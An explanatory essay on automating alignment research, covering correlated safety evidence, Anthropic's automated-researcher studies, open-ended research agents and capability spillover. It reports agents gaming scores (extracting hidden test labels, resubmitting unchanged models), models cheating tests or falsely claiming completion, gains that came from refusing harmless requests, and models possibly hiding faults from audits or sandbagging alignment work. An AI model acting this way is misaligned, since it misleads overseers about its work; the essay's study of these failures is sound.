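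They distinguish fuzzy tasks that people judge well from those they judge badly. It's hard to define what a bus looks like, but anyone can say whether there is one in a picture. Human judgement is systematically wrong on what they call a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task". For example, physicists in the nineteenth century widely accepted that light travels through a substance called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and the theory of special relativity in 1905. Physicists had decades to correct their mistake, but alignment researchers may not get the same chance to correct a mistaken safety assessment.

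An overall safety assessment involves at least two tasks of this kind. The first is measurement. Researchers can't safely give an advanced AI the chance to do serious harm, so they use stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and must judge how well the results apply to the real system. If they misjudge this, a study's conclusion can be wrong even though its data are accurate. The second task is combining the evidence, which can go wrong even if every study is right.

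Human researchers make both sorts of mistake as well. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why the mistakes in AI research may be harder to find:

- Training rewards the AI for research that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people miss.
- AI systems make mistakes that no human would make, and reviewers don't know to look for them.
- Copies of one model have the same weights and training data, so they are likely to be wrong about the same things.
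- AI can produce far more research, which puts reviewers under pressure to hurry and makes hidden connections between studies harder to trace.
- A method for aligning superintelligence may depend on concepts or arguments that people can't follow.

Current models already make their work look better than it is. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that AI systems oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks.

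People did catch these failures, though, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still relatively easy to spot. They do not measure how many mistakes remain after review in AI research compared with human research. Their point about copies seems the hardest to answer, because sharing weights is what makes a model easy to copy. Developers have more control over the volume of research, since they can ask for fewer studies or accept a slower schedule to give reviewers more time.

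So far, people have mostly chosen the measurements that AI agents try to improve. Once agents design the measurements too, a mistake in one measurement could spread to every study that relies on it.

### Ten tests that share an assumption

A calculation shows how much harm shared mistakes can do. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a new AI is scheming, and then it passes ten tests. Suppose also that a scheming AI passes each test a third of the time, while one that isn't scheming always passes. Each pass then favours "not scheming" by three to one.

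If the tests are independent, together they favour "not scheming" by 3¹⁰ (59,049) to one. The odds of scheming fall from 1:4 to about 1:236,000, a probability of roughly 0.0004%.

Now suppose that all ten tests depend on one assumption about how AI models work, and that there is a 10% chance it is false. If it is false, every AI passes every test, whether or not it is scheming. After ten passes, the chance of scheming is about 2.4%, more than 5,000 times as high as before. The ten passes raise the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to about 12%. If it is false, the chance of scheming is still 20%, and 20% of 12% is about 2.4%.

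| Evidence | Chance that the AI is scheming |
|---|---|
| No tests | 20% |
| Ten independent tests | 0.0004% |
| Ten tests that share an assumption with a 10% chance of being false | 2.4% |
| One hundred tests that share the same assumption | 2.4% |
| Two sets of five tests, each with its own assumption that has a 10% chance of being false | 0.27% |
| Ten tests that share an assumption with a 1% chance of being false | 0.25% |

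Ninety extra tests make almost no difference. Developers would gain far more by checking the assumption, or by replacing half of the tests with ones that don't depend on it. Automated research makes it easy to run more tests, so a developer could collect a huge number of results that are hardly better evidence than ten.

The 10% in this example is made up, and in practice nobody would know the right figure. Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example of ten papers that all rely on the "persona selection model", a theory of how AI agents behave. Researchers can see that kind of connection if they look for it, but others are less obvious, because a group of studies can depend on each other even when no two of them do. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new AI learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible fails at once.

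Asking an AI to pick out the few most important papers could simplify the problem, but people would have to trust its judgement of which papers matter. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent carry out a few new studies that capture the findings of the whole body of research. Developers could check these studies by testing whether another agent can predict the original conclusions from them, and people would have much less to read.

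### Can training or AI help remove the mistakes?

More human feedback won't be enough on tasks that people judge badly. Bowkis and colleagues consider two alternatives, generalization and scalable oversight.

Generalization means training an AI on a task people can grade and hoping that the skill carries over to a harder task they can't grade. For instance, developers could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it learns to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the AI learns to predict the results of flawed tests. Nobody can directly check whether the skill carried over, because that would require grading the harder task. Researchers would need either a theory of generalization good enough to predict whether the skill carries over or a better way to grade.

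Scalable oversight might improve the grading of alignment research. In one version, AI helps break a hard question into smaller ones, people answer those, and a procedure combines the answers. Some of the smaller questions will still need judgement. For example, experts may disagree about how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model is to Agent N+1. The method is still useful if each smaller question is easier than the original, but whether that is true for alignment research is an open question.

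Combining the answers is even harder. In debate, a well-known form of scalable oversight, two AIs argue in front of a human judge, who may only have to settle one decisive step. This works well for a chain of deductions, but a safety assessment combines many probabilities that depend on each other, and existing methods have no satisfactory way to combine them. A judge using these methods could assess all ten tests in the example correctly and still arrive at 0.0004%.

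Leike acknowledged part of this problem in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), where he wrote that automated research might be held back by fuzzy tasks such as research taste, the sense of which questions are worth pursuing. A critic of the post thought the problem went deeper, because even routine coding involves many small judgements about what to plot and which patterns to mention, and nobody can check them all. The reply was that most of these judgements don't matter much, and that people will keep reviewing the important results for some time and can correct shared errors as they find them. The respondent also conceded that getting models to do better at fuzzy tasks is one of the plan's biggest weak points, with little progress so far.

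Researchers can at least measure how well people judge alignment research before much depends on their judgment. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use an AI to hide mistakes in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Non-experts could also attempt tasks that only experts can grade, using different kinds of AI help. These experiments would show which review methods catch more mistakes, though only mistakes somebody already knows about.

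### Checking a pivotal act

People could more easily tell whether a pivotal act had succeeded. If an AI set out to melt the world's advanced chips, they could check whether the chips had melted. They would still have to predict how soon someone could build new ones, but that is a more familiar kind of question than whether an AI is hiding its goals.

The operators of a pivotal act, however, must approve the plan before they see its result, and the plan may be as hard to check as a safety assessment. They need the AI because it can find plans that people can't, so they may be unable to tell why a plan would work or what else it would do. Some of the checking would be normal science in Carlsmith's sense. Engineers could test parts of a molecular machine in a sealed laboratory and find many of their mistakes that way, but they couldn't test a worldwide release in advance. Ten simulations might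 all use the same wrong model of how the machines behave outdoors, and the calculation would then be the same as for ten tests of a scheming AI.

A research programme needs such an approval for every generation of AI, but its developers can practise on weak systems whose mistakes do little harm, and improve their checks before they build a dangerous one. Bowkis and colleagues warn that these checks may stop working once AI is more capable than the people checking it.

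## What have AI systems achieved in alignment research so far?

In 2026, AI agents did well on alignment problems where a program could score every attempt, and badly on research questions where experts had to judge the finished paper. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, offers a way to say how much of the job this covers. He divides the work into three types:

- Empirical research means designing and running experiments once somebody has settled what to aim for.
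- Conceptual research means working out what to aim for, how to get there and how to measure progress.
- Direct alignment work means making a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by checking its training data or watching it during training.

He counts designing benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, as conceptual research. The people who run an experiment now usually choose the test too, and that choice is often the hardest part. But agents may be able to do the rest of the experiment long before anyone trusts them to decide what counts as a good result.

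### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

Wen and colleagues gave their agents the problem of training a strong model from a weaker model's judgements. This is a small version of supervising an AI smarter than people. The weak model stands in for the human supervisor and labels training examples, sometimes wrongly, and the strong model has to learn the task from those labels.

The measure of success was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

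PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

Here *W* is the weak model's accuracy, *S* is the strong model's accuracy after it learns from the weak model's labels, and *C* is the strong model's accuracy after it learns from correct labels. If *W* is 60% and *C* is 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means *S* is about 65%, and a PGR of 0.97 means *S* is just over 79%.

In the study's main comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a task about which chatbot answers people prefer. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work at a cost of about $18,000.

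The agents had several advantages. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could build on the researchers' code for the older methods. They could also submit unlimited solutions for scoring on the test data. Wen and colleagues admit that this weakened the test, since the agents could keep whatever happened to suit those questions.

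Results on other tasks are therefore a better guide. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, still double the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but lowered performance in coding. The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 found no measurable gain.

Many of the methods were simple. One trains the strong model first on the half of the examples that the weak model is most confident about, then more cautiously on all of them. Another keeps only the examples whose labels fit the way the strong model already groups similar cases. Wen and colleagues understood and checked such ideas in far less time than they would have needed to invent them. For this kind of research, at least, Leike was right that checking is easier than producing.

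The agents also raised their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it had the strong model ignore its teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs to see if they worked instead of learning to judge them. Agents also extracted hidden test labels by changing a single prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

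PGR couldn't measure progress on a real superintelligence, because calculating *C* requires correct labels. The researchers had these labels because people can already judge chatbot answers, school mathematics and short programs. Anthropic hopes that a method that works on many gradable tasks would also work on tasks nobody can grade, and could then train agents to judge fuzzier research. The uneven transfer from chat to code is a reason for caution. Anthropic wrote that the result doesn't make AI models "general-purpose alignment scientists", because it had picked a problem unusually well suited to automation.

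### Ten failures that developers can measure

The second Anthropic study applied the same approach to faults that developers worry about in real products. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, assigned teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents to ten alignment failures, one at a time, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The failures include sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief; deception, where it makes a false statement despite having the correct information; and prompt injection, where it follows instructions that someone has hidden in a document.

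Each team worked in a loop:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research and wrote a shared guide to it.
2. Five research agents read the guide and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, and each chose a method to try.
3. An AI reviewer approved the method only if it used no benchmark data and no answers copied from a stronger model.
4. The agent's program trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
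5. A separate evaluator scored the result, and the agent posted it for the others.

The research agents repeated steps 2 to 5 for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped improving.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated the share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that training had closed. It combined these shares with a geometric mean. A weak result on one benchmark lowers a geometric mean more than an ordinary average. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is only 40%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall.

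Scores rose for all ten failures. The best method closed 82% of the gap for deception but only 26% for sycophancy. For every failure, the best method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvement carried over when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Some of these gains look smaller in an open-ended audit, in which one Claude model invents a situation that might provoke the fault and talks to the target model, and another scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, with 10 the most harmful. In three-turn conversations, the best method for prompt injection lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1. The best method for deception lowered it only from 7.5 to 5.7, despite closing 82% of the benchmark gap, and a method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well. Further benchmark gains had apparently stopped making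 the model more honest in conversation, although two failures are too few to establish a pattern.

The choice of benchmarks also mattered a lot. When one team worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap there. The same method closed only 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and widened it by 12% on a third. The agents found methods that generalize because people had already collected several different tests of the same fault, and Cotton-Barratt would class collecting those tests as conceptual research.

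In two longer runs, twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten failures at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. They reduced all ten in both models. But many of the largest apparent gains came from models that refused harmless requests. A check for such refusals accounted for 69 of the 73 rejected submissions in the smaller model's run. The top submission scored 48 out of 100 but failed the check, and the best acceptable one scored 22. Without the check, the agents would have reported a less useful model as a much safer one.

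A later monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score through random variation. One of them reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became the reported method. The true rate could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the suspected cases, and it may not recognize some of its own tricks as cheating.

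Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later removed "reliably" and added "well-characterized", which limits the claim to failures that researchers already understand well enough to test for. They also added "largely" to the claim that the methods preserved general capability, and described the human researchers' methods as "one-shot".

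### Did the agents beat experienced researchers?

The phrase "one-shot" refers to the study's comparison between the agents and human researchers. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years, each with a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to propose a training method, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

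But the researchers wrote a proposal that somebody else implemented, and they never saw how their ideas performed or had a chance to revise them. The agents typically had about 150 scored attempts at each failure, so they could see what went wrong and try again. The best of 150 noisy scores will also be somewhat too high by luck alone.

The scoring made this difference larger. A method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities scored zero, however much safer it made the model. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed this check and improved on the original model. A researcher who saw such a result after half an hour of training might have fixed it with a small adjustment. A fair comparison would have let people run and revise their ideas too.

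Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labour rather than as a direct comparison. People would choose the tests, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine what the agents find. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the cost of training the models, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

The study also found that agents did no better in thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea than in thirty that didn't. The agents still depended on human research, because every run included an initial survey of the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own better answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. In a test without internet access, removing the survey reduced the share of the sycophancy gap that the agents closed from 29% to 21%, though the researchers ran each version only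 once.

### Training a nearly equal model

Most of this was empirical research on models that nobody plans to deploy. The experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 is closer to direct alignment work, because Opus 4.8 is a commercial product. The resulting model scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The score combines the number of failures that improved with the share of each gap that the training closed.

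These figures don't mean that Sonnet did nine-tenths of Anthropic's alignment work. The early version had already received some training with alignment-relevant data. Sonnet worked directly to improve the audit score and kept the best of its attempts. A released model also has to behave well in many situations that the audit doesn't cover.

The experiment was also meant to show a model aligning a stronger successor, but the two models were almost equally capable. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158. Developers who use each generation to align the next would take steps of a similar size, so the experiment is a relevant test of one small step. It doesn't show how many such steps would work in a row.

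### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how agents perform without a score to improve, using the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is receiving data unlike its training data. Only the first is close to alignment.

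An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on AI use and further credit for experiments. The researchers who had originally spent months on that question then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Their findings were unpublished, so the agent couldn't look them up.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised the researchers' colleagues, since nine of the eleven who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the researchers gave the papers 2 ("reject") and 1 ("strong reject") out of 6.

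The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak tests. The agent studying personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of that paper's authors, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

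Feedback didn't help the agents much. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed better data or a new approach. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether their AI reviewers can recognize good research or would have rejected any paper, because both papers were bad.

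Human reviewers have accepted AI-written papers. One system's paper passed review at a workshop in 2025, and another's, produced with some human help, was accepted into the main proceedings of a language research conference. Kirgis and colleagues give such results little weight. A developer can generate many papers cheaply and report only the successes, and a reviewer with a few hours may not be able to tell whether a result is correct.

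Kirgis and colleagues' own study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. A second attempt at one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in similar ways. The result applies to the agents of mid-2026 and may not hold for long. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test stronger models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

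The agents that failed here and the agents that reduced ten alignment failures ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. The two set-ups differed in several ways, but the score is the most likely explanation for the different results. Anthropic has suggested that many cheap experiments might make up for poor research taste. That works if there is a reliable way to identify the successes. Without one, an agent has to judge for itself when to persist with an idea, and the agents that failed here gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours.

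Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents even dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. But an agent that tries a few signals and concludes that no signal exists could make the same mistake when looking for signs of scheming. Bowkis and colleagues fear this kind of outcome, in which honest research leads to a misleading safety assessment.

### How far the results reach

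In Cotton-Barratt's terms, agents can now do much of the empirical research on failures that people know how to measure. An early trial of direct alignment work on one commercial model was promising. The agents did little of the conceptual research, because people chose the failures, most of the benchmarks and the rules against gaming them. The open-ended case studies suggest that agents would have done this work badly.

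Conceptual research matters most for superintelligence. Cotton-Barratt thinks that anyone who automated it well would be "approximately done", because the resulting system could prepare the automation of everything else. Empirical and direct work might keep several generations of AI safe enough to avoid a catastrophe, but developers would have to wonder with each new generation whether their methods still worked. He adds that people may become better at building aligned systems than at measuring alignment. In that case, agents that maximize a measurement could produce a worse system than developers who follow their best judgement.

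Chen and colleagues recognize part of this problem. If a failure is new or rare, nobody has a benchmark for it, so the agents have no score to improve. They suggest training a model on past generations of models to predict which failures will appear in the next. They also expect some failures to show up only when an AI works for days at a time. Agents can't try hundreds of solutions if each test takes days, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

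A more capable model might also learn to hide a fault during the test. Paul Christiano argues that current training produces models that seek high scores, and that penalizing them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says that nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes. If he is right, a lower measured rate of cheating could come from a more honest model or from one that hides its cheating better. In the joint runs, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model more likely to show that it had noticed the audit, but a model that noticed without showing it would have passed.

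Some researchers find the trend reassuring. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Leike's view that developers can improve their safeguards gradually as models improve. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who recently left AI safety research, thinks people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it. Automated experiments speed up that learning. But Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, says the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people, and nobody has yet seen how current methods cope with it.

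The 2026 experiments couldn't test this, because the AI doing the research was never much less capable than the AI it studied. Claude Opus 4.6 was far more capable than the 4-billion-parameter "strong" model whose training it improved. Claude Opus 4.8 had a similar advantage over most of its subjects, and Sonnet 5 was almost level with Opus 4.8. People trying to align a superintelligence, and any human-level AI helping them, would be far less capable than the AI they were studying.

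## Does automating alignment research also speed up AI capabilities?

An AI agent that can make a language model less sycophantic can probably also make it better at programming. The Anthropic agents that worked on sycophancy chose a training method, wrote the code, ran it on a GPU and read the score. If their leaderboard had recorded programming ability instead, they would have needed different benchmarks and a few different rules, but hardly any new skills. Cotton-Barratt thinks the abilities needed to automate empirical alignment research overlap "very heavily" with those needed to automate capabilities research (work that makes AI more powerful).

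Tests of research ability rarely separate alignment research from capabilities research. One benchmark, CORE-Bench, gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Researchers need this skill both to check a finding about deception and to copy a rival's published method for training stronger models.

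### Three routes of spillover

Capability spillover is progress towards more powerful AI that results from work meant to make AI safe. Some of it happens when developers build an automated researcher, before it does any alignment research. The researcher has to write reliable code, run experiments for hours or days and recover from its own errors. Training a model to do these things makes it more capable, whatever it works on afterwards.

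The alignment plan is responsible for that progress only to the extent that developers wouldn't have made it anyway. Leike expected others to automate machine learning research regardless, and Cotton-Barratt thinks the industry is on track to do so. The plan adds almost nothing to capabilities if a company would have trained the same model to sell to programmers, but it adds more if a safety team invents a better way to build research agents and the rest of the company adopts it.

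Developers can also immediately reassign a finished automated researcher to capabilities work, without retraining it. A thief who has copied the model can do the same. Competition encourages developers to make this switch because they can sell a more capable model, whereas better evidence about scheming brings in little direct revenue.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's figures for a sample week in July 2026. Safety received about 6% of the computing power that the company used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research and development. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative, and that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. Even so, most of Anthropic's computing power for AI-driven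 research that week went to other things, although the company has published several experiments in automated alignment research.

Finally, the findings themselves can make AI more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as alignment research, and people preferred InstructGPT, which was trained with it, to a much larger model that wasn't. The 2026 experiments on training a strong model with a weak one could have a similar effect. A successful method makes a model better at tasks such as mathematics and coding despite poor labels. Any developer would want that, because good labels are expensive.

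Not every alignment finding makes models more capable. The methods that reduced ten alignment failures in small models also seemed to make those models slightly worse at following precise instructions. A test for scheming doesn't improve a model's abilities, although a developer who trusts the test may release the model sooner.

### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, more capable AI helps developers make AI more capable still. In the safety loop, developers with safe access to capable AI use it to get better at handling the next, more capable systems. He most fears that huge amounts of fast AI labour will drive the capabilities loop while safety still depends on a small number of slow humans.

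Their relative speed matters because the danger comes from one finishing before the other. Suppose that, at today's pace, alignment research needs another 8 years to produce a method that works on superintelligence, and capabilities research needs another 10 years to produce the superintelligence. Nobody knows the real figures, but these show what happens when AI speeds up the work:

| Speed-up in alignment | Speed-up in capabilities | Alignment ready after | Superintelligence possible after |
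|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 8 years | 10 years |
| 10 times | 10 times | 0.8 years | 1 year |
| 4 times | 10 times | 2 years | 1 year |

If both become ten times faster, alignment still finishes first, but its lead shrinks from two years to about ten weeks. That could be too short for other developers to adopt the method or for governments to react. If alignment was already going to finish second, equal gains won't change that. If capabilities research becomes ten times faster and alignment only four times faster, alignment finishes a year too late. With these starting figures, alignment needs to become more than eight times faster to finish first when capabilities research becomes ten times faster.

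Automation could plausibly make capabilities research ten times faster and alignment research only four times faster. By the formula for Leike's plan, automating 90% of a job produces a tenfold speedup, while automating 75% produces a fourfold one. This gap would arise if people had to check a quarter of alignment work but only a tenth of capabilities work. Human review has already become the constraint on ordinary engineering at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

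Capabilities research also helps alignment research by producing AIs that are better at research, which alignment teams can then use. A developer who avoided every advance in capabilities would therefore give up automated alignment research too. But automated alignment research needs *safe* access to these AIs, while automated capabilities research can continue without it for some time, because a company can use an untrustworthy AI to look for faster training methods and measure whether they work.

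### Is capabilities research easier to automate?

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate because its results are easier to measure. Developers can ultimately judge it by how much money AI earns or, later, by how many chips and how much electricity the world produces. They can judge alignment only through human opinions, which may be wrong. Developers can also usually recover from a failure in capabilities research and try again.

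If this difference is inherent in the two problems, no amount of work on automating alignment will remove it. The commenter added that experts have no agreed way to estimate that risk, so the people who worry about it least will push ahead fastest. The commenter thought preventing this would require norms or laws that slow capabilities research.

Carlsmith replied that he basically agreed. He thinks it very possible that capabilities research is easier to automate, and he wants capability restraint (deliberately slowing or halting work on more powerful AI) even if automated alignment research succeeds. In his essay, he also counts a lot of capabilities research as "number-go-up" work, the kind that is easiest to check.

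But he gives reasons to think the gap may be smaller than the argument suggests. Many alignment experiments resemble work in biology or physics, which people have a fairly good record of judging. Capabilities research also has some evaluation problems, as does most other work that companies would like to automate. A developer that can't tell good research from bad can't automate drug discovery or the design of better AI either. Developers therefore have strong commercial reasons to solve these problems, and alignment researchers could use the solutions.

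Another commenter gave an example from neuroscience. Two sources gave different times, roughly 1 and 10 milliseconds, for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemicals. Repeating both experiments would only reproduce both numbers. In the commenter's view, one experiment had measured something else, and a scientist would have to suspect this before looking for the error. An AI that never had such suspicions would be a poor scientist in any field, so companies will want to train AI to have them. Carlsmith agreed, but pointed out that biologists can then run an experiment to check. He worries about questions that no experiment or proof would settle in time.

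The same commenter raised a harder problem. If an AI reports a flaw in a paper, people can usually check whether the flaw is real, but if it reports none, they can't check whether it missed one. Carlsmith didn't see why this was worse than asking an AI for a better model architecture, where people can test a suggestion but don't know what else the AI might have suggested. The comparison works for producing ideas but less well for assessing safety, because a developer who never hears of a better architecture loses some efficiency, while one who never hears of a fatal flaw may release a misaligned AI.

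Carlsmith acknowledges limits to this reassurance. Mistakes in other fields may do less harm, so companies might settle for evaluation methods that are too weak for alignment. Companies might also automate capabilities research well before the rest of science, in which case better evaluation methods would arrive with little time left for alignment. Alignment is also a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train an AI on and few experts to grade its attempts. And a scheming AI could do honest work on capabilities while deliberately doing worse at alignment, which would widen the gap between the two for reasons unrelated to evaluation.

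### Evidence from inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development is done by AI. The index appears in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, alongside figures on agent oversight and computing power use. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic describes AI at this level as leading the work.

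Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It rated more than 90% of the work at levels where AI collaborates or leads, and none at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, and it acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's own work. The index also covers only who does the work, so it doesn't measure how much AI speeds up the research.

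In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic's safety policy uses the same multiple in a threshold for capabilities progress, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI doing the research.

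METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, soon challenged the August finding. It spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It also compared the public risk report with a private version and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

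The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause this. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. If so, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast.

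Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would exaggerate the change. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.)

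On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had published an assessment saying that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this. Both statements can be true, because the assessment is about a single model and the filing is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

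OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both "deep learning and alignment", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Deep learning is the technique behind today's leading models, so improving it generally makes AI more capable. In 2023, OpenAI had planned an automated researcher specifically for alignment. The newer goal doesn't specify how the system will divide its time between alignment and deep learning.

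These goals and measurements all concern AI research in general. They are good evidence that the capabilities loop has started at Anthropic, but nobody has published a comparable estimate for alignment research. METR's estimate is also limited to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to check. A model that improves quickly on those tasks may improve much more slowly at deciding whether its successor is safe.

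### Spillover from a pivotal-act project

A pivotal act also requires advanced AI, and the people building it would speed up AI capabilities to some degree. An AI that can design molecular machines is a large advance in capabilities, and the methods used to train it might work equally well for training an AI to program.

Once the system existed, though, its builders might find it easier to prevent other uses. An AI that knows chemistry but very little about computer science would be of limited use for building a stronger AI. The builders could also keep their methods secret, since they need only one system to succeed once. People running an alignment programme have more reason to publish, because an alignment method protects people only from the AIs of developers who use it. If a pivotal act worked, it would also stop other developers from using anything that had leaked to build a dangerous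 system.

Keeping the system narrow would be difficult because, as Yudkowsky argued, abilities tend to bring closely related ones with them. Secrecy also has drawbacks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts to METR's report, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but he accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. A secret pivotal-act project would be even harder to check, because outsiders would have no chance to find a mistake before the project carried out its plan.

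### How developers could limit it

The most direct way to favour alignment is to reserve computing power for it, and OpenAI's pledge of 20% to superalignment was one attempt. If a company raised the safety share of its AI-driven research from 12% to 50%, safety would have about four times as much computing power, and everything else would have about 43% less. If people still had to read the results, the relative speed of safety and other research would change by less than their computing power, so the company would need more reviewers too. A reserve also works only if the company reports what the agents do with it. Anthropic already uses an automatic monitor to check every action its research agents take before it is executed, so recording which project each agent is working on should be feasible.

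Safety teams can also choose work that the rest of the industry is unlikely to do. Cotton-Barratt doesn't think speeding up the automation of empirical alignment research is a priority, because AI companies will build agents for running experiments anyway. He would rather prepare for it by working out what those agents should measure. He also favours helping AI do conceptual research, such as by collecting good examples to train on, building software that gets more out of existing models, and designing benchmarks for conceptual skill. This would address the shortage of training data that Carlsmith describes. Cotton-Barratt warns that helping with conceptual research is "somewhat fraught", because an AI that is better at theory could also contribute to dangerous technologies.

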